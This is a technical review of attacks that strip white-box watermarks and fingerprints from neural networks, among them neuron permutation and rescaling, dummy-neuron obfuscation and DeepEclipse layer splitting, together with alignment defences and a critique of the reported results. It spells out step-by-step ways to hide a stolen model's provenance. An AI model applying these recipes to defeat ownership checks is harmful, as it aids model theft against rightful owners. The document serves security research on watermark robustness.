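In *And Then There Were None* (2022), Yan, Pan and colleagues defeated nine schemes without changing any network's structure. They defeated the same nine with structural obfuscation in 2023. For the 2022 study, they marked networks using the designers' own code and settings. They then randomly reordered the neurons in every layer, multiplied each neuron's weights by a random power of two between 1 and 65,536, and flipped signs at random. The study appeared at a conference the next year as *Cracking White-box DNN Watermarks via Invariant Neuron Transforms* (2023).

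Every mark had a bit error rate of 0% before the attack. The table gives the rate afterward.

| Scheme | Rescaled | Reordered | Signs flipped | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged weights, random key | 46.9% | 54.4% | 66.3% | 50.6% |
| Weights, learned reader (RIGA) | 44.2% | 33.7% | 52.0% | 49.8% |
| Largest weights only | 2.7% | 47.7% | 52.0% | 52.3% |
| Signs of normalization scales | 0% | 46.9% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
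| QR code in a pruning mask | 0% | 48.4% | 0% | 48.4% |
| Average activations (DeepSigns) | 47.5% | 51.9% | 59.4% | 50.6% |
| Hidden state of a captioning network | 0% | 48.1% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| Private passport | 48.3% | 50.4% | 50.0% | 52.2% |
| Passport with separate averages | 22.1% | 50.5% | 44.8% | 51.7% |

The networks performed exactly as well as before. The one marked with Uchida's random key, for example, scored 91.55% on CIFAR-10 before and after.

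Several schemes resist rescaling because their verifiers check only the signs of individual numbers, and multiplying by a positive factor never changes a sign. This protects the marks in the normalization scales and the captioning network's hidden state. The pruning mask resists both rescaling and sign flips because a weight of zero stays zero when multiplied by any factor. The scheme that reads only the largest weights lost just seven of its 256 bits to rescaling, probably because most of the rows it averages lie within one channel, where every weight is multiplied by the same factor.

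Private passports also rely on signs, but rescaling defeats them. When the thief rescales one layer, the next layer's weights change to compensate. Ordinary inputs reach that next layer already rescaled, but the passport is a fixed block of numbers that the owner feeds in directly, so nothing offsets the changed weights. The owner also can no longer show that the network works with the right passport, which is the other half of the proof. Accuracy with the private passport fell from 67.89% to 0.30% in the original scheme and from 72.74% to 1.00% in the version with separate averages.

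Reordering neurons damages all nine marks, though about two thirds of the bits in RIGA's mark can still be read correctly. RIGA sorts the weights before giving them to the detector used to hide the mark, but not before giving them to the reader. Yan and colleagues showed that reordering also damages Uchida's mark, because a thief who reorders every layer also changes the order of each layer's inputs. Lukas and colleagues had thought this mark was immune to reordering.

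A thief has reason to combine the changes, because a single change can produce so many wrong bits that the reading looks suspicious. Flipping signs alone gave Uchida's mark 106 wrong bits out of 160, and an unrelated network would produce that many less than once in 30,000 tries.

The thief does not need to alter every neuron. Rescaling fewer than 10% of them erased Uchida's mark completely, probably because a channel multiplied by tens of thousands dominates the verifier's average. With separate passport averages, altering one neuron in 16 made only 8% of the bits wrong but reduced accuracy with the passport to 1%.

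Yan and colleagues point out that a thief who chooses the flips, instead of making them at random, can make the signs of the normalization scales encode the thief's own signature, without training or loss of accuracy. An owner who registered the key before the theft would still have the earlier registration date, but would first have to recover the original mark.

### Restoring the order from responses

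Any number of reorderings and rescalings of one layer amounts to a single permutation and one scaling factor per neuron. The marked weights are all still in the file, so a verifier who can work out that permutation can move them back. Yan and colleagues had expected a chain of different changes to be hard to reverse.

Li, Wang and Zhu (2021), in *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*, identify neurons by how they respond to specially made inputs. The owner first runs the training data through the network and records the marked layer's outputs. Sorting these outputs into two equal-sized groups and averaging each gave about 0 and 2.5. The owner then assigns each neuron a 160-bit code, with codes that differ from one another in many positions. Finally, the owner makes 160 trigger inputs, one for each position. They keep the network's weights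 frozen and adjust each trigger until every neuron's output is close to 0 or 2.5, as its code requires. A neuron whose code begins 01 should output about 0 on the first trigger and 2.5 on the second.

To check a suspect network, the verifier feeds in the triggers and records each neuron's 160 outputs. Each output becomes a 0 or a 1, depending on which of the two averages is closer. The verifier moves each neuron to the place of the stored code that differs least from the neuron's 160 bits, then reads the mark with the original key. The network does not change, but the owner has to store the triggers, the two averages and the list of codes as well as the watermark key.

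Alignment using the owner's triggers returned 98.4% of the neurons in a 128-neuron layer to their original positions. For ResNet-18, reordering had reduced the share of successful ownership checks to 0% under all four watermarking schemes tested, and alignment raised it to between 95% and 99%. If the thief also fine-tuned the network, the success rate after alignment was only 69.4% for Uchida's scheme. It rose to 90.3% when the owner had also fitted the triggers to six altered versions of the network, three fine-tuned and three pruned. With those same triggers, the rate was only 74.3% after pruning and reordering.

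Ordinary training pictures put only 1.0% of the neurons back in their original places, and random noise only 2.3%. These low rates for simpler inputs are puzzling because reordering doesn't change any neuron's response to a given input, so the old responses should reappear exactly, in different places. The 2023 follow-up study recovered the order perfectly with both kinds of input, so the special triggers are probably unnecessary.

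Li and colleagues also overstate how many errors the codes can correct. They say the codes could tolerate flips in up to 40% of their positions, but they calculated this from a condition that is necessary but not sufficient. In any set of 64 codes of 160 bits each, the two most similar codes differ in at most 81 positions. A thief who flips 41 of those positions in one code, or about 26% of its bits, can make its neuron look more like the other code's neuron.

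Rescaling is a more serious problem. If the thief divides a neuron's activation by 5, an output of 2.5 becomes 0.5, which is closer to 0, so every 1 in the code turns into a 0. Li and colleagues suggest normalizing the weights first or sorting outputs into fewer groups, but they already used only two.

### Matching neurons to the reference copy

An owner who keeps a reference copy can compare the neurons' weights directly. In *Find the Lady*, De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023) first tried ranking neurons by the overall size of their weights, but some sizes differed by only about 0.00001, so slight rounding changed the ranking. Cosine similarity worked better. It compares the directions of two lists of weights and ignores their overall size, giving 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions.

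In the small network, the original first neuron has the weights (2, −1). In the version with both changes, its cosine similarity is 0.32 to (1, 1), 1 to (0.4, −0.2) and −0.71 to (−1, 3). The verifier therefore correctly picks the second neuron, even though the thief rescaled it. In a deeper network, the verifier has to start at the input and undo the changes one layer at a time, because rescaling one layer distorts the directions of the next layer's weights. De Sousa Trias and colleagues also recommend checking the weights' lengths, since cosine similarity alone would not detect a change of scale.

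They reordered the neurons in one layer of each of nine kinds of network and then altered the weights. The method restored every neuron in every network they fine-tuned for a tenth of the original training time. It also worked on a VGG-16 image classifier after they rounded its weights to two bits, which raised its error from 10% to 88%. The exception was YOLO, an object detector. Pruning 91% of one layer raised its error only from 48.7% to 50%, but the method then restored just 66% of the neurons.

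NeuronMap, from Li and colleagues' 2023 study, compares the neurons' responses instead of their weights and recovers their order and scaling factors. The verifier feeds the same inputs to the reference copy and the suspect network. For the inputs (1, 1) and (0, 1), the small network's three neurons originally respond with (1, 0), (2, 3) and (2, 1). After both changes, the responses are (2, 1), (0.2, 0) and (2, 3). The second is 0.2 times (1, 0), so it must come from the original first neuron, and the thief must have divided that neuron's incoming weights by 5. Undoing both changes restores the outgoing weights 1, 2 and −1 and the message 0110.

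They tested NeuronMap on six networks, including a language model, with three watermarks and two fingerprints. Their score was the chance that a marked copy matches better than an unrelated network, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Reordering and rescaling both marked layers lowered the score to 0.59 or less, and NeuronMap brought it back to 1.00 in every case, with as few as ten inputs. When the thief had also pruned and fine-tuned the network, the lowest score was 0.94, about the same as after pruning and fine-tuning alone.

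Sign flips through a normalization layer need separate treatment. They leave the neuron's final output unchanged, so the verifier can't detect them from its responses. The verifier could look for a cosine similarity near −1 and flip those neurons back. But simply making the signs of the normalization scales match the reference copy would be wrong, because if those signs carry the owner's message, this would write it into any network.

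Alignment can also create false matches in other ways. A layer of 64 neurons has about 2²⁹⁶ possible orders, but there are only 2²⁵⁶ messages of 256 bits, so a verifier who searched for the best-matching order could probably find the owner's message in an unrelated network. The verifier therefore has to choose the order from the weights or responses, without using the message. Even then, moving an unrelated network's neurons to where they fit best makes its weights look more like the owner's, so the owner should set the match threshold using unrelated networks aligned in the same way.

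Li and colleagues found no additional false matches, but they used only 20 unrelated networks of each design. In one layer of an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input, the aligned weights of related and unrelated networks became indistinguishable once pruning removed more than 60% of the weights. They consider this risk insignificant because pruning 60% of a ResNet-34 lowered its accuracy by 86.7 points. That seems optimistic, because ordinary compression sometimes removes more than 60% of a single layer's weights.

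### Reading quantities that ignore order and scale

The owner could avoid alignment by putting the mark in a quantity that reordering and rescaling do not affect. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning*, credit Zeng and colleagues (2023) with using products of weight matrices for this purpose. The reason it works follows from the matrix form:

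W₂′W₁′ = W₂D⁻¹P⁻¹PDW₁ = W₂W₁.

For the small network, the product is 1·(2, −1) + 2·(−1, 3) − 1·(1, 1) = (−1, 4). After both changes, it is −1·(1, 1) + 5·(0.4, −0.2) + 2·(−1, 3), which is again (−1, 4). A key applied to these two numbers gives the same message for both versions.

This reduces capacity, since nine weights have become two numbers. In the middle of a deep network, the product still depends on the order and scale of the layers on either side. Li, Wang and Zhu preferred alignment partly because order-free readings lose information and partly because alignment works with existing schemes.

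Another approach, which Tang and colleagues attribute to Zhang and colleagues (2024), measures how similarly a layer responds to different inputs. The small network's activations are (1, 2, 2) for one input and (0, 3, 1) for the other. Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 8, whatever order the neurons are in. But if the thief multiplies the second neuron's activations by 5, the result rises to 152. The approach's similarity measure, CKA, cancels a scaling factor shared by the whole layer but not factors that differ between neurons.

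Tang and colleagues' own scheme splits each convolutional kernel into components of different frequencies and puts the mark in frequencies that fine-tuning should barely change. They prove that reordering and rescaling the kernels reorders and rescales these components in the same way. This is weaker than proving that the components stay the same, because a verifier who reads them by position, as Jiang and colleagues found most do, still needs to know their order.

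Alignment and order-free readings also assume that the number of neurons has not changed. The 2021 method has one code for each original neuron, so an added neuron could be assigned a position that belongs to an original one. NeuronMap ignores surplus neurons because its designers think an added neuron is unlikely to respond like an original one, but a thief who has the model file can copy an original neuron.

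Matrix products have the same weakness. Suppose the small network receives only inputs that are zero or positive, as layers after a ReLU do. If the thief added a fourth neuron with incoming weights (−1, −1), it would always output zero, so the thief could give it an outgoing weight of 5 without affecting any answer. The product would change from (−1, 4) to (−6, −1), flipping the sign of its second number. Yan and colleagues exploited this dependence on an unchanged structure in their 2023 attack.

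## Testing the mark against dummy neurons

A thief with the model file can disrupt both alignment and order-free readings by adding neurons that together have no effect on the output. Yan and colleagues call a group of added neurons dummy neurons if the enlarged network computes the same function as the original. The definition applies to the whole group because two neurons that would each change the output can cancel each other.

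Their attack, neural structural obfuscation, adds such groups to every hidden layer and then disguises them. It takes only random numbers and some arithmetic. The thief doesn't need to train the model further, have any data or know anything about the watermark.

### Three constructions

The simplest dummy neuron has all its outgoing weights or all its incoming weights set to zero. If the outgoing weights are zero, the next layer multiplies the neuron's activation by zero. If the incoming weights and the bias are zero, the activation is ReLU(0) = 0. In either case, the weights on the other side can be anything. For example, adding a neuron with incoming weights (4, 7) and outgoing weight 0, or one with incoming weights (0, 0) and outgoing weight 9, would not change the small network's answers. But a verifier can find such neurons by looking for rows of zeros and can safely delete them, so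 Yan and colleagues treat this construction as a warm-up.

A clique is a group of two or more neurons that all have the same incoming weights u and whose outgoing weights v₁, …, v_d sum to zero. They all have the same activation a = ReLU(u·x), so together they contribute

v₁a + … + v_d a = (v₁ + … + v_d)a = 0.

A split replaces a neuron with d copies that keep its incoming weights, so each copy has the same activation a as the original. The copies' outgoing weights v₁, …, v_d sum to the original's outgoing weight v, so together they contribute (v₁ + … + v_d)a = va, as the original did.

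The table shows a clique and a split in the small network. The clique has incoming weights (1, 2) and outgoing weights 3 and −3. The split divides the second neuron's outgoing weight of 2 into 5 and −3.

| Change | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, −1), (−1, 3), (1, 1) | 1, 2, −1 | 3 | 5 |
| Clique added | (2, −1), (−1, 3), (1, 1), (1, 2), (1, 2) | 1, 2, −1, 3, −3 | 3 | 5 |
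| Second neuron split | (2, −1), (−1, 3), (−1, 3), (1, 1) | 1, 5, −3, −1 | 3 | 5 |

For the input (1, 1), each clique neuron has an activation of 3, so together they contribute 3·3 − 3·3 = 0. The two halves of the split neuron each have an activation of 2, so together they contribute 5·2 − 3·2 = 4, the same as the original neuron.

Both proofs use only the fact that neurons with equal inputs have equal activations, so cliques and splits also work with tanh or any other activation function. The neurons in a group must have the same bias, though, and if batch normalization follows the layer, they also need the same scale, shift and stored statistics. For a neuron with zero incoming weights, batch normalization turns the sum of 0 into −γμ/σ + β. The thief has to choose settings that make this value zero or negative, so that ReLU outputs 0.

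Yan and colleagues treat group normalization the same way, but group normalization averages over several channels at once, so a dummy channel could change the values of its neighbors. A thief could probably avoid this by adding whole groups of channels.

### One equation for all three

Jiang and colleagues describe every such change with one matrix M. If y is the list of a layer's activations before the change and y′ the list afterward, the thief picks M so that y = My′ and replaces the next layer's weights W with W′ = WM. The next layer then computes

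W′y′ = WMy′ = Wy,

which is what it computed before.

For the split in the table, M has the rows (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 2.5, −1.5, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying the outgoing weights (1, 2, −1) by M gives (1, 5, −3, −1). The shares 2.5 and −1.5 sum to one, which is the condition for a split.

The equation also implies that when several layers in a branched network receive the same activations, the thief must rewrite the weights of all of them. In a ResNet, layers joined by a shortcut must have their added channels in the same positions, so Yan and colleagues add the same share of dummy neurons at the same positions in every layer. In Inception networks, which run convolutions with several kernel sizes side by side, they make the outgoing weights cancel or add up separately within each branch.

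### Disguising the added neurons

A verifier who knows about cliques and splits could search for neurons with identical incoming weights. To prevent this, the thief works from the last hidden layer back to the first.

Suppose the clique's two inputs are activations p and q from an earlier layer. Both clique neurons have incoming weights (1, 2), so both compute ReLU(p + 2q). The thief splits the neuron that produces p into two copies, and can divide its outgoing weight between them differently for each neuron that receives p. If one clique neuron gets weights 4 and −3 from the copies and the other gets −1 and 2, their incoming weights become (4, −3, 2) and (−1, 2, 2), which look unrelated. Both neurons still compute ReLU(p + 2q), because 4 − 3 and −1 + 2 both equal 1.

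If the thief had split the earlier layer first and then added the clique, the clique neurons would have received identical weights from both copies. Working backward therefore hides the groups in every layer except the first one with dummy neurons, because no split layer comes before it.

The sizes of the weights could also reveal the dummy neurons. The thief draws all but one of a group's outgoing weights from the range of values that the original neurons have, but the last weight must make the sum zero. In a clique of ten, it has to cancel nine random weights, so it is typically about three times as large as the others. Rescaling can reduce this difference and also hides the zero sum. If the thief doubles one clique neuron's incoming weights to (2, 4) and halves its outgoing weight to 1.5, the outgoing weights are 1.5 and −3, which no longer sum to zero. For the input (1, 1), the activations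 are 6 and 3, so the clique's total contribution is still 1.5·6 − 3·3 = 0.

Finally, the thief shuffles the layer. Otherwise, the cliques would sit together at the end, and the verifier could simply cut them off.

### Changing the size of the kernels

In a convolutional layer, the thief can also enlarge the kernels. Adding a ring of zeros turns a 3 × 3 kernel into a 5 × 5 one. If the thief also adds one more pixel of blank border on each side of the layer's input, the output does not change.

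A ring of zeros is easy to spot, so Yan and colleagues fill it in. They split every channel of the preceding layer into two copies, which produce identical maps. Each kernel in the next layer that received the original channel becomes a pair, one for each copy. The thief writes any numbers into the ring of one kernel and their opposites into the ring of the other, such as 7 in one corner and −7 in the same corner of the other kernel. Since the two kernels slide over identical maps, the rings' contributions cancel.

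In Uchida and colleagues' test, the verifier averaged the marked layer's weights into a list of 576 numbers, nine for each of 64 input channels. After kernel expansion, the layer would have 128 input channels with 25 numbers each, so the list would have 3,200.

### A reading that fails and a reading of noise

After the thief adds the clique, the small network has five outgoing weights, but each row of the owner's key still has three numbers, so the verifier's program stops with an error and produces no message.

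The same happens with eight of the nine schemes that Yan and colleagues tested. In Uchida's scheme, one dummy channel in the preceding layer lengthens the list from 576 numbers to 585. Marks in the normalization scales produce too many bits, and the QR code in a pruning mask becomes too large to scan. Liu, Weng and Zhu's scheme, which reads only the largest weights, is the exception. It always arranges a layer's weights into rows of a fixed length, so it still returns a message, though not necessarily the right one.

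An error message is not evidence that the network wasn't stolen, and a few lines of code that cut the list to the expected length would prevent the error. The result the verifier reads after that fix matters more. In slides for their conference talk, Yan and colleagues label the error "Unexecutable" and the result after the fix "Almost random".

To repair each layer, Yan and colleagues have the verifier delete the neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights have the smallest average magnitude, until the layer is back to its original size. They took the idea from Liu, Weng and Zhu's scheme.

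Suppose the thief puts one clique neuron at the start of the small network's layer and the other at the end, so that the outgoing weights are −3, 1, 2, −1 and 3. The neurons' average weight sizes, including incoming weights, are 2, 1.33, 2, 1 and 2. The verifier has to delete two neurons and picks those with the smallest averages, 1.33 and 1, which are both originals. The remaining outgoing weights are (−3, 2, 3). Applying the key gives the sums −5, −4, 7 and 6, so the message is 0011 instead of 0110, and two of the four bits are wrong.

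Trimming fails in larger networks for the same reason. The thief chose the dummy weights to resemble the original ones, so the rule deletes originals as well as dummies. Each mistake also moves other neurons out of place. If the thief inserts one dummy at a random position and the verifier deletes one original at another random position, the neurons between them, on average a third of the layer, shift by one place. With five insertions and five wrong deletions, about 63% of the layer is out of place, even if the thief never shuffled it.

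### Nine schemes after trimming

As in their 2022 study, Yan and colleagues marked one network with each scheme. They then added increasing numbers of dummy neurons. The table gives each network's score, which the attack did not change, and the BER above which they considered the mark removed. The last column gives the errors they report for individual cases after trimming.

| Scheme | Network and data | Score before and after | Limit on BER | Quoted error |
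|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged weights, random key | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.55% | 43.86% | Above 50% |
| Weights, learned reader (RIGA) | Inception-V3, faces | 95.90% | 42.74% | 76.04% (split) |
| Signs of normalization scales | DCGAN, birds | 54.33 (FID, an image-quality score) | 41.96% | 55.86% |
| Largest weights only | ResNet-18, Caltech-256 | 55.05% | 43.77% | 57.57% (clique) |
| QR code in a pruning mask | ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 66.40% | 34.50% | None given |
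| Average activations (DeepSigns) | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 89.94% | 42.68% | 47.59% (split) |
| Hidden state of a captioning network | ResNet-50 with LSTM, photographs | 72.06 (BLEU-1) | 46.22% | 56.95% (clique), 52.60% (split) |
| Private passport | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 67.94% | 46.26% | 51.25% |
| Passport with separate averages | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 74.78% | 45.79% | 56.17% (split) |

The constructions guarantee unchanged scores, so these results mainly confirm that the code works. In most cases, adding fewer than 5% dummy neurons pushed the rescaled error above 50%. The 51.25% for private passports comes from a network with half as many dummy neurons as original neurons. Its message, "this is my signature", had turned into a string of accented letters and symbols.

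Yan and colleagues rescale each bit error rate (BER) so that every scheme's limit is 50%. They multiply the BER by 50%, divide by the scheme's own limit, and cap the result at 100%. They adapted this method from *SoK*, which counts correct bits instead of wrong ones.

The quoted cases seem to mix ordinary and rescaled bit error rates. The message has 160 bits, and 82 wrong bits make exactly 51.25%, so the figure for private passports is an ordinary rate. No whole number of wrong bits gives the 76.04% for RIGA, the 55.86% for the normalization scales or the 47.59% for DeepSigns, but 104, 75 and 65 wrong bits give exactly these figures after rescaling. The ordinary rates would then be 65%, 46.9% and 40.6%. (Yan and colleagues describe the 55.86% as the share of matching bits, which is probably a slip.) The 57.57% for the scheme that reads only the largest weights also looks rescaled, from about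 50.4%.

DeepSigns had an error rate of 40.6%, below its limit of 42.68%, so by the study's own rule the mark survived, although Yan and colleagues quote this case as a success for the attack. The mark would still be poor evidence of theft, because if the bits behaved like fair coins, about one in 90 unrelated networks would match at least as well. The other quoted figures are above their limits on either interpretation.

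### The mark in the pruning mask

The QR code is a partial exception. The scanner could not read it after the thief added only 1% dummy neurons, but the mark remained robust once the verifier trimmed the layers to their original size. Yan and colleagues conclude that this scheme would resist structural obfuscation better than the others if it handled mismatched sizes. They do not explain why, but the code's error correction probably helps once the grid has the right dimensions.

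The result is hard to reconcile with their 2022 study, in which reordering the neurons made 48.4% of this mark's bits wrong. Trimming does not restore the order, so the network with the surviving QR code was probably not fully shuffled. If so, the result shows that the mark can withstand added neurons, but not whether it can withstand the complete attack.

Jiang and colleagues tested the same nine schemes again in 2026, with shuffling and rescaling, and got a different result for the QR code mark. They added 20% or 50% dummy channels to four kinds of image network trained on handwritten digits, and up to 100% to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. Accuracy never changed. Before the attack, the similarity between the message and the reading was at least 90% for every scheme. Afterward, it was between 37.5% and 64.1%, and between 39% and 57% for the mark in the pruning mask.

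Their thief also applied several constructions in sequence, whereas Yan and colleagues had mostly tested them one at a time. But the attack was milder in how it split neurons. Each copy received an equal share of the original's outgoing weights instead of a random share, which made the copies easier to recognize.

### Separating dummy neurons from shuffling

Since shuffling alone damages all nine marks, it might account for most of the wrong bits in these tests. To find out, researchers would have to compare readings from networks with only dummy neurons, only shuffling, and both.

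Jiang and colleagues' data look suited to part of this comparison. They repeated the ResNet-18 test with 20% dummy channels and no deliberate shuffling or rescaling. But the readings from the attacked networks match those from the shuffled ones to four decimal places, for all nine schemes and all five versions of the attack. Shuffling the channels should have changed at least some bits. Either the same readings appear in both tables by mistake, or the verifier's program did not depend on the order of the channels, perhaps because it returned a substitute value when the sizes did not fit.

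The second explanation seems likely for at least one scheme. For private passports, the similarity is 40.62% in nearly every test of an attacked network, regardless of the design, dataset, construction or number of added channels. Real noise would vary between networks. The constant value suggests that the program could not read the mark and returned a fixed output, so the figure should count as a failed reading rather than a message with 59% wrong bits.

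There is strong evidence that the complete attack defeats existing verifiers, but weaker evidence on how much the dummy neurons contribute. Their clearest effect is to make the verifier's program fail. They also undermine the repairs for reordering. After the second neuron is split, a verifier who compares responses finds two neurons that match the original perfectly, but their outgoing weights are 5 and −3 instead of the 2 that the key needs.

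### The same attack on a fingerprint

Structural obfuscation can also affect methods that embed nothing in the model. *Copy, Right?* (2021) introduced one such method, a fingerprint called DeepJudge. The owner supplies some training or test data, and DeepJudge selects examples from it and turns them into extreme test cases. It uses these to compute several distances between the suspect and original models, and compares each distance with a threshold based on unrelated models. A vote over the results decides whether the suspect is a copy.

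Four of DeepJudge's six distances compare what happens inside the two networks, so they need layers of matching size. The other two compare the networks' answers, which the attack does not change. Yan and colleagues tested the four internal distances with the thresholds that DeepJudge's designers recommended. They could not compute any of the four on the enlarged networks without trimming. The table gives the distances after trimming. A distance below the threshold suggests a copy, and an unaltered copy has a distance of 0 on all four.

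| Distance between | Threshold | Zero weights | Clique | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron outputs | 1.79 | 3.82 | 259.20 | 0.03 |
| Neuron activations | 6.14 | 113.78 | 8.1 | 1.31 |
| Layer outputs | 6.89 | 8.16 | 1,309.98 | 1.61 |
| Layer activations | 3.01 | 3.17 | 7.97 | 0.88 |

Yan and colleagues' claim that DeepJudge fails to verify the stolen model holds for all three constructions if the verifier does not trim the layers, but only for zero weights and cliques if the verifier does. After a split and trimming, all four distances are well below their thresholds, so DeepJudge would still recognize the copy.

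The failure with zero weights is also easy to repair. Two of the four distances are only slightly above their thresholds. Before trimming, a verifier could delete every neuron whose incoming or outgoing weights are all zero, which would restore the original network. Only the clique causes a failure that such a simple check would not fix.

Splitting probably does less harm because its dummy neurons are copies of original ones. If trimming deletes one copy and leaves another, the remaining neuron still responds as the original did. The distance of 0.03 between neuron outputs suggests the neurons were still close to their original positions, since shuffling would have paired most of them with the wrong counterparts. A thief who split the neurons and then shuffled them might therefore do much better against DeepJudge than the table suggests.

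### What the attack costs the thief

As Yan and colleagues note, the attack takes very little computation to carry out. The thief draws random numbers and writes a new file, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of weights in that file. But the thief then has to run a larger network for as long as the copy is in use.

Jiang and colleagues calculate how much dummy channels enlarge the model. Adding a share ρ of dummy channels to every layer makes each layer 1 + ρ times as wide. A layer in the middle of the network gains both inputs and outputs, so its number of weights grows by a factor of up to (1 + ρ)². Adding 5% more channels therefore gives about 10% more weights, adding 20% gives 44% more, and doubling the width gives four times as many. Repeated rounds multiply the effect, so three rounds of 20% roughly triple the number of weights. The number of multiplications for each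 answer grows at about the same rate in these layers.

Kernel expansion adds many more weights. Filling the rings requires doubling the number of channels, and a 5 × 5 kernel has 25 weights instead of the nine in a 3 × 3 kernel. A thief who did this throughout a network would end up with about 11 times as many weights in its middle layers.

Large dummy weights can also cause small errors. The contributions of a clique cancel mathematically, but computers round every number, so the difference between two very large contributions may not be exactly zero. Jiang and colleagues note that even adding the numbers in a different order can slightly alter the result. The thief can keep these errors negligible by choosing dummy weights of ordinary size, which the disguise requires anyway.

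Most thieves would probably accept the extra memory and computation, because a small number of dummy neurons is enough to stop the verifier's program and disrupt simple trimming. With 5% dummy neurons, the stolen network needs about a tenth more memory and computation and keeps all of its accuracy. Reordering and rescaling don't increase the memory or computation needed to run the network, so a thief who expects the verifier to use an unmodified reading procedure has little reason to add neurons. Adding them becomes worthwhile when the owner has a reference copy and can put reordered neurons back in place.

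## Testing the mark against split and merged layers

A thief can replace a whole layer instead of adding neurons to it. DeepEclipse, an attack that Pegoraro and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, does this without data, training or knowledge of the watermark. A basic version leaves the network's outputs unchanged, and a stronger version changes them slightly.

### Passive and active verifiers

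The basic version of the attack targets what Pegoraro and colleagues call a passive verifier. The owner tells this verifier which layers carry the mark, and the verifier follows the scheme's reading procedure exactly. If the procedure fails, the verifier stops and the attack succeeds. An active verifier inspects the whole network and tries to undo the thief's changes. Pegoraro and colleagues imagine this happening in a trial, where the parties may have to disclose more about their models.

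By this definition, a program that halts with an error when it reaches a dummy neuron is a passive verifier. Yan and colleagues took a modest step toward an active verifier by trimming the enlarged layers.

### Splitting a layer in two

A fully connected layer multiplies its inputs x by a weight matrix W. The thief picks a random matrix H and a matrix H⁺ that undoes it, so that H⁺H is the identity matrix, which leaves everything it multiplies unchanged. Then

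Wx = H⁺(HWx).

Splitting replaces one layer with two, a mixing layer with weights HW and a restoring layer with weights H⁺ and the original bias. Neither layer stores the original weights W. H can have more rows than the original layer has neurons, which also changes the layer's shape. In that case H⁺ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ, which exists for almost any random H.

The small network's hidden neurons have incoming weights (2, −1), (−1, 3) and (1, 1). Suppose H adds their weighted sums in pairs: first and second, second and third, first and third. The mixing layer then has weights (1, 2), (0, 4) and (3, 0), and the restoring layer has weights (½, −½, ½), (½, ½, −½) and (−½, ½, ½). For the input (1, 1), the mixing layer gives 3, 4 and 3, and the restoring layer turns these back into the original sums 1, 2 and 2. ReLU follows as before, and the output is still 3.

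*Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) had already put inserted layers to a harmless use, making trained networks deeper by adding layers that start as the identity and then training further. Each new layer goes after a ReLU. This works because applying ReLU twice gives the same result as applying it once, which isn't true of a sigmoid. DeepEclipse splits only the matrix multiplication, before the activation function, so its basic version works with any activation function.

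However, two layers with no activation function between them look odd. Pegoraro and colleagues suggest choosing H so that every weight in the mixing layer is positive. If the inputs come from an earlier ReLU, they are never negative, so the thief can then add a ReLU after the mixing layer without changing the output. The mixing weights in the example are all zero or positive, which is enough. Large layers often have no suitable H. With random weights, one exists only about half the time when a layer has twice as many inputs as neurons, and almost never when it has many times more. A thief could get around this by sending each sum and its negative through separate ReLUs, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, but that doubles the width.

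An active verifier can undo the basic split with one multiplication, because H⁺(HW) = W. In the example, ½(1, 2) − ½(0, 4) + ½(3, 0) = (2, −1). The verifier needs neither a reference copy nor knowledge of H.

### Merging the restoring layer into the next one

The stronger version removes the restoring layer as a separate object. The thief multiplies it into the next layer, whose weights W₂ become W₂H⁺, and drops the ReLU that stood between them. A verifier who now multiplies the two neighbors gets

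(W₂H⁺)(HW) = W₂W,

which is the product of two original layers instead of the marked matrix itself.

In the small network, the outgoing weights change from (1, 2, −1) to (2, 0, −1). The owner's key gives the sums 2, 4, −1 and −3, so the message is 1100 instead of 0110. Multiplying the neighboring layers gives (−1, 4), and two numbers are not enough to determine nine weights.

Merging the layers removes the ReLU between them, so the merged network matches the original exactly only for inputs that make no hidden sum negative. For the input (1, 1), all the hidden sums are positive, and the output is still 3. For (0, 1), the first neuron's sum is −1, which ReLU would have turned into 0. Without ReLU, the −1 counts, and the output is 4 instead of 5.

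Some researchers have proposed hiding a mark in the product, here (−1, 4), so that it survives reordering and rescaling. Such a mark should also survive merging, which leaves the product unchanged, but Pegoraro and colleagues did not test one.

### Reshaping convolution filters

The basic attack on convolutional layers is the kernel expansion described earlier, which adds a ring of zeros around each kernel. Yan and colleagues disguised the ring with numbers that cancel out, but DeepEclipse's stronger version fills it with noise that isn't cancelled.

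The thief sets the noise by multiplying the smallest absolute weight in a filter by ten and by a random number averaging 0.33. An alternative formula based on the median weight does more damage. The thief then multiplies the whole layer by a constant λ and divides the next layer's weights by λ. The noise is small, probably about a hundredth of a typical weight in a filter with 576 weights. But a 5 × 5 kernel has 16 positions in its outer ring, so with 64 input channels each output channel gains 1,024 unwanted weights, nearly all with the same sign. Their contributions add up and change the network's answers.

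This disguise looks weak because the original kernel is still in the middle, multiplied only by λ. A 3 × 3 kernel fits inside a 5 × 5 one in nine positions, and a verifier could try them all. Uchida's scheme uses only the signs of sums, which a positive λ doesn't change, so the central position should return the message without errors. Multiplying the ring and the kernel by the same λ leaves the ring as conspicuous as before, although Pegoraro and colleagues argue that the noise hides the kernel's position. In their algorithm as printed, all the entries in a filter's ring have the same value.

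### Guessing which layers carry the mark

The stronger version reduces accuracy, so the thief would like to apply it only to marked layers. DeepEclipse looks for them with a discrete Fourier transform, which treats a layer's weights as a signal and measures how strongly it oscillates at each frequency. The thief averages the results over a sliding window of 1,000 points and checks how much the average fluctuates. Pegoraro and colleagues found that marked layers had smoother curves, although marked convolutional layers also had sharp jumps at both ends.

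The evidence for this is a set of plots, without a cutoff or a detection rate. For the convolutional case, the plots compare the marked layer with the layers before and after it, which could differ from it for reasons unrelated to the mark. Comparing the same layer in marked and unmarked networks would be a fairer test.

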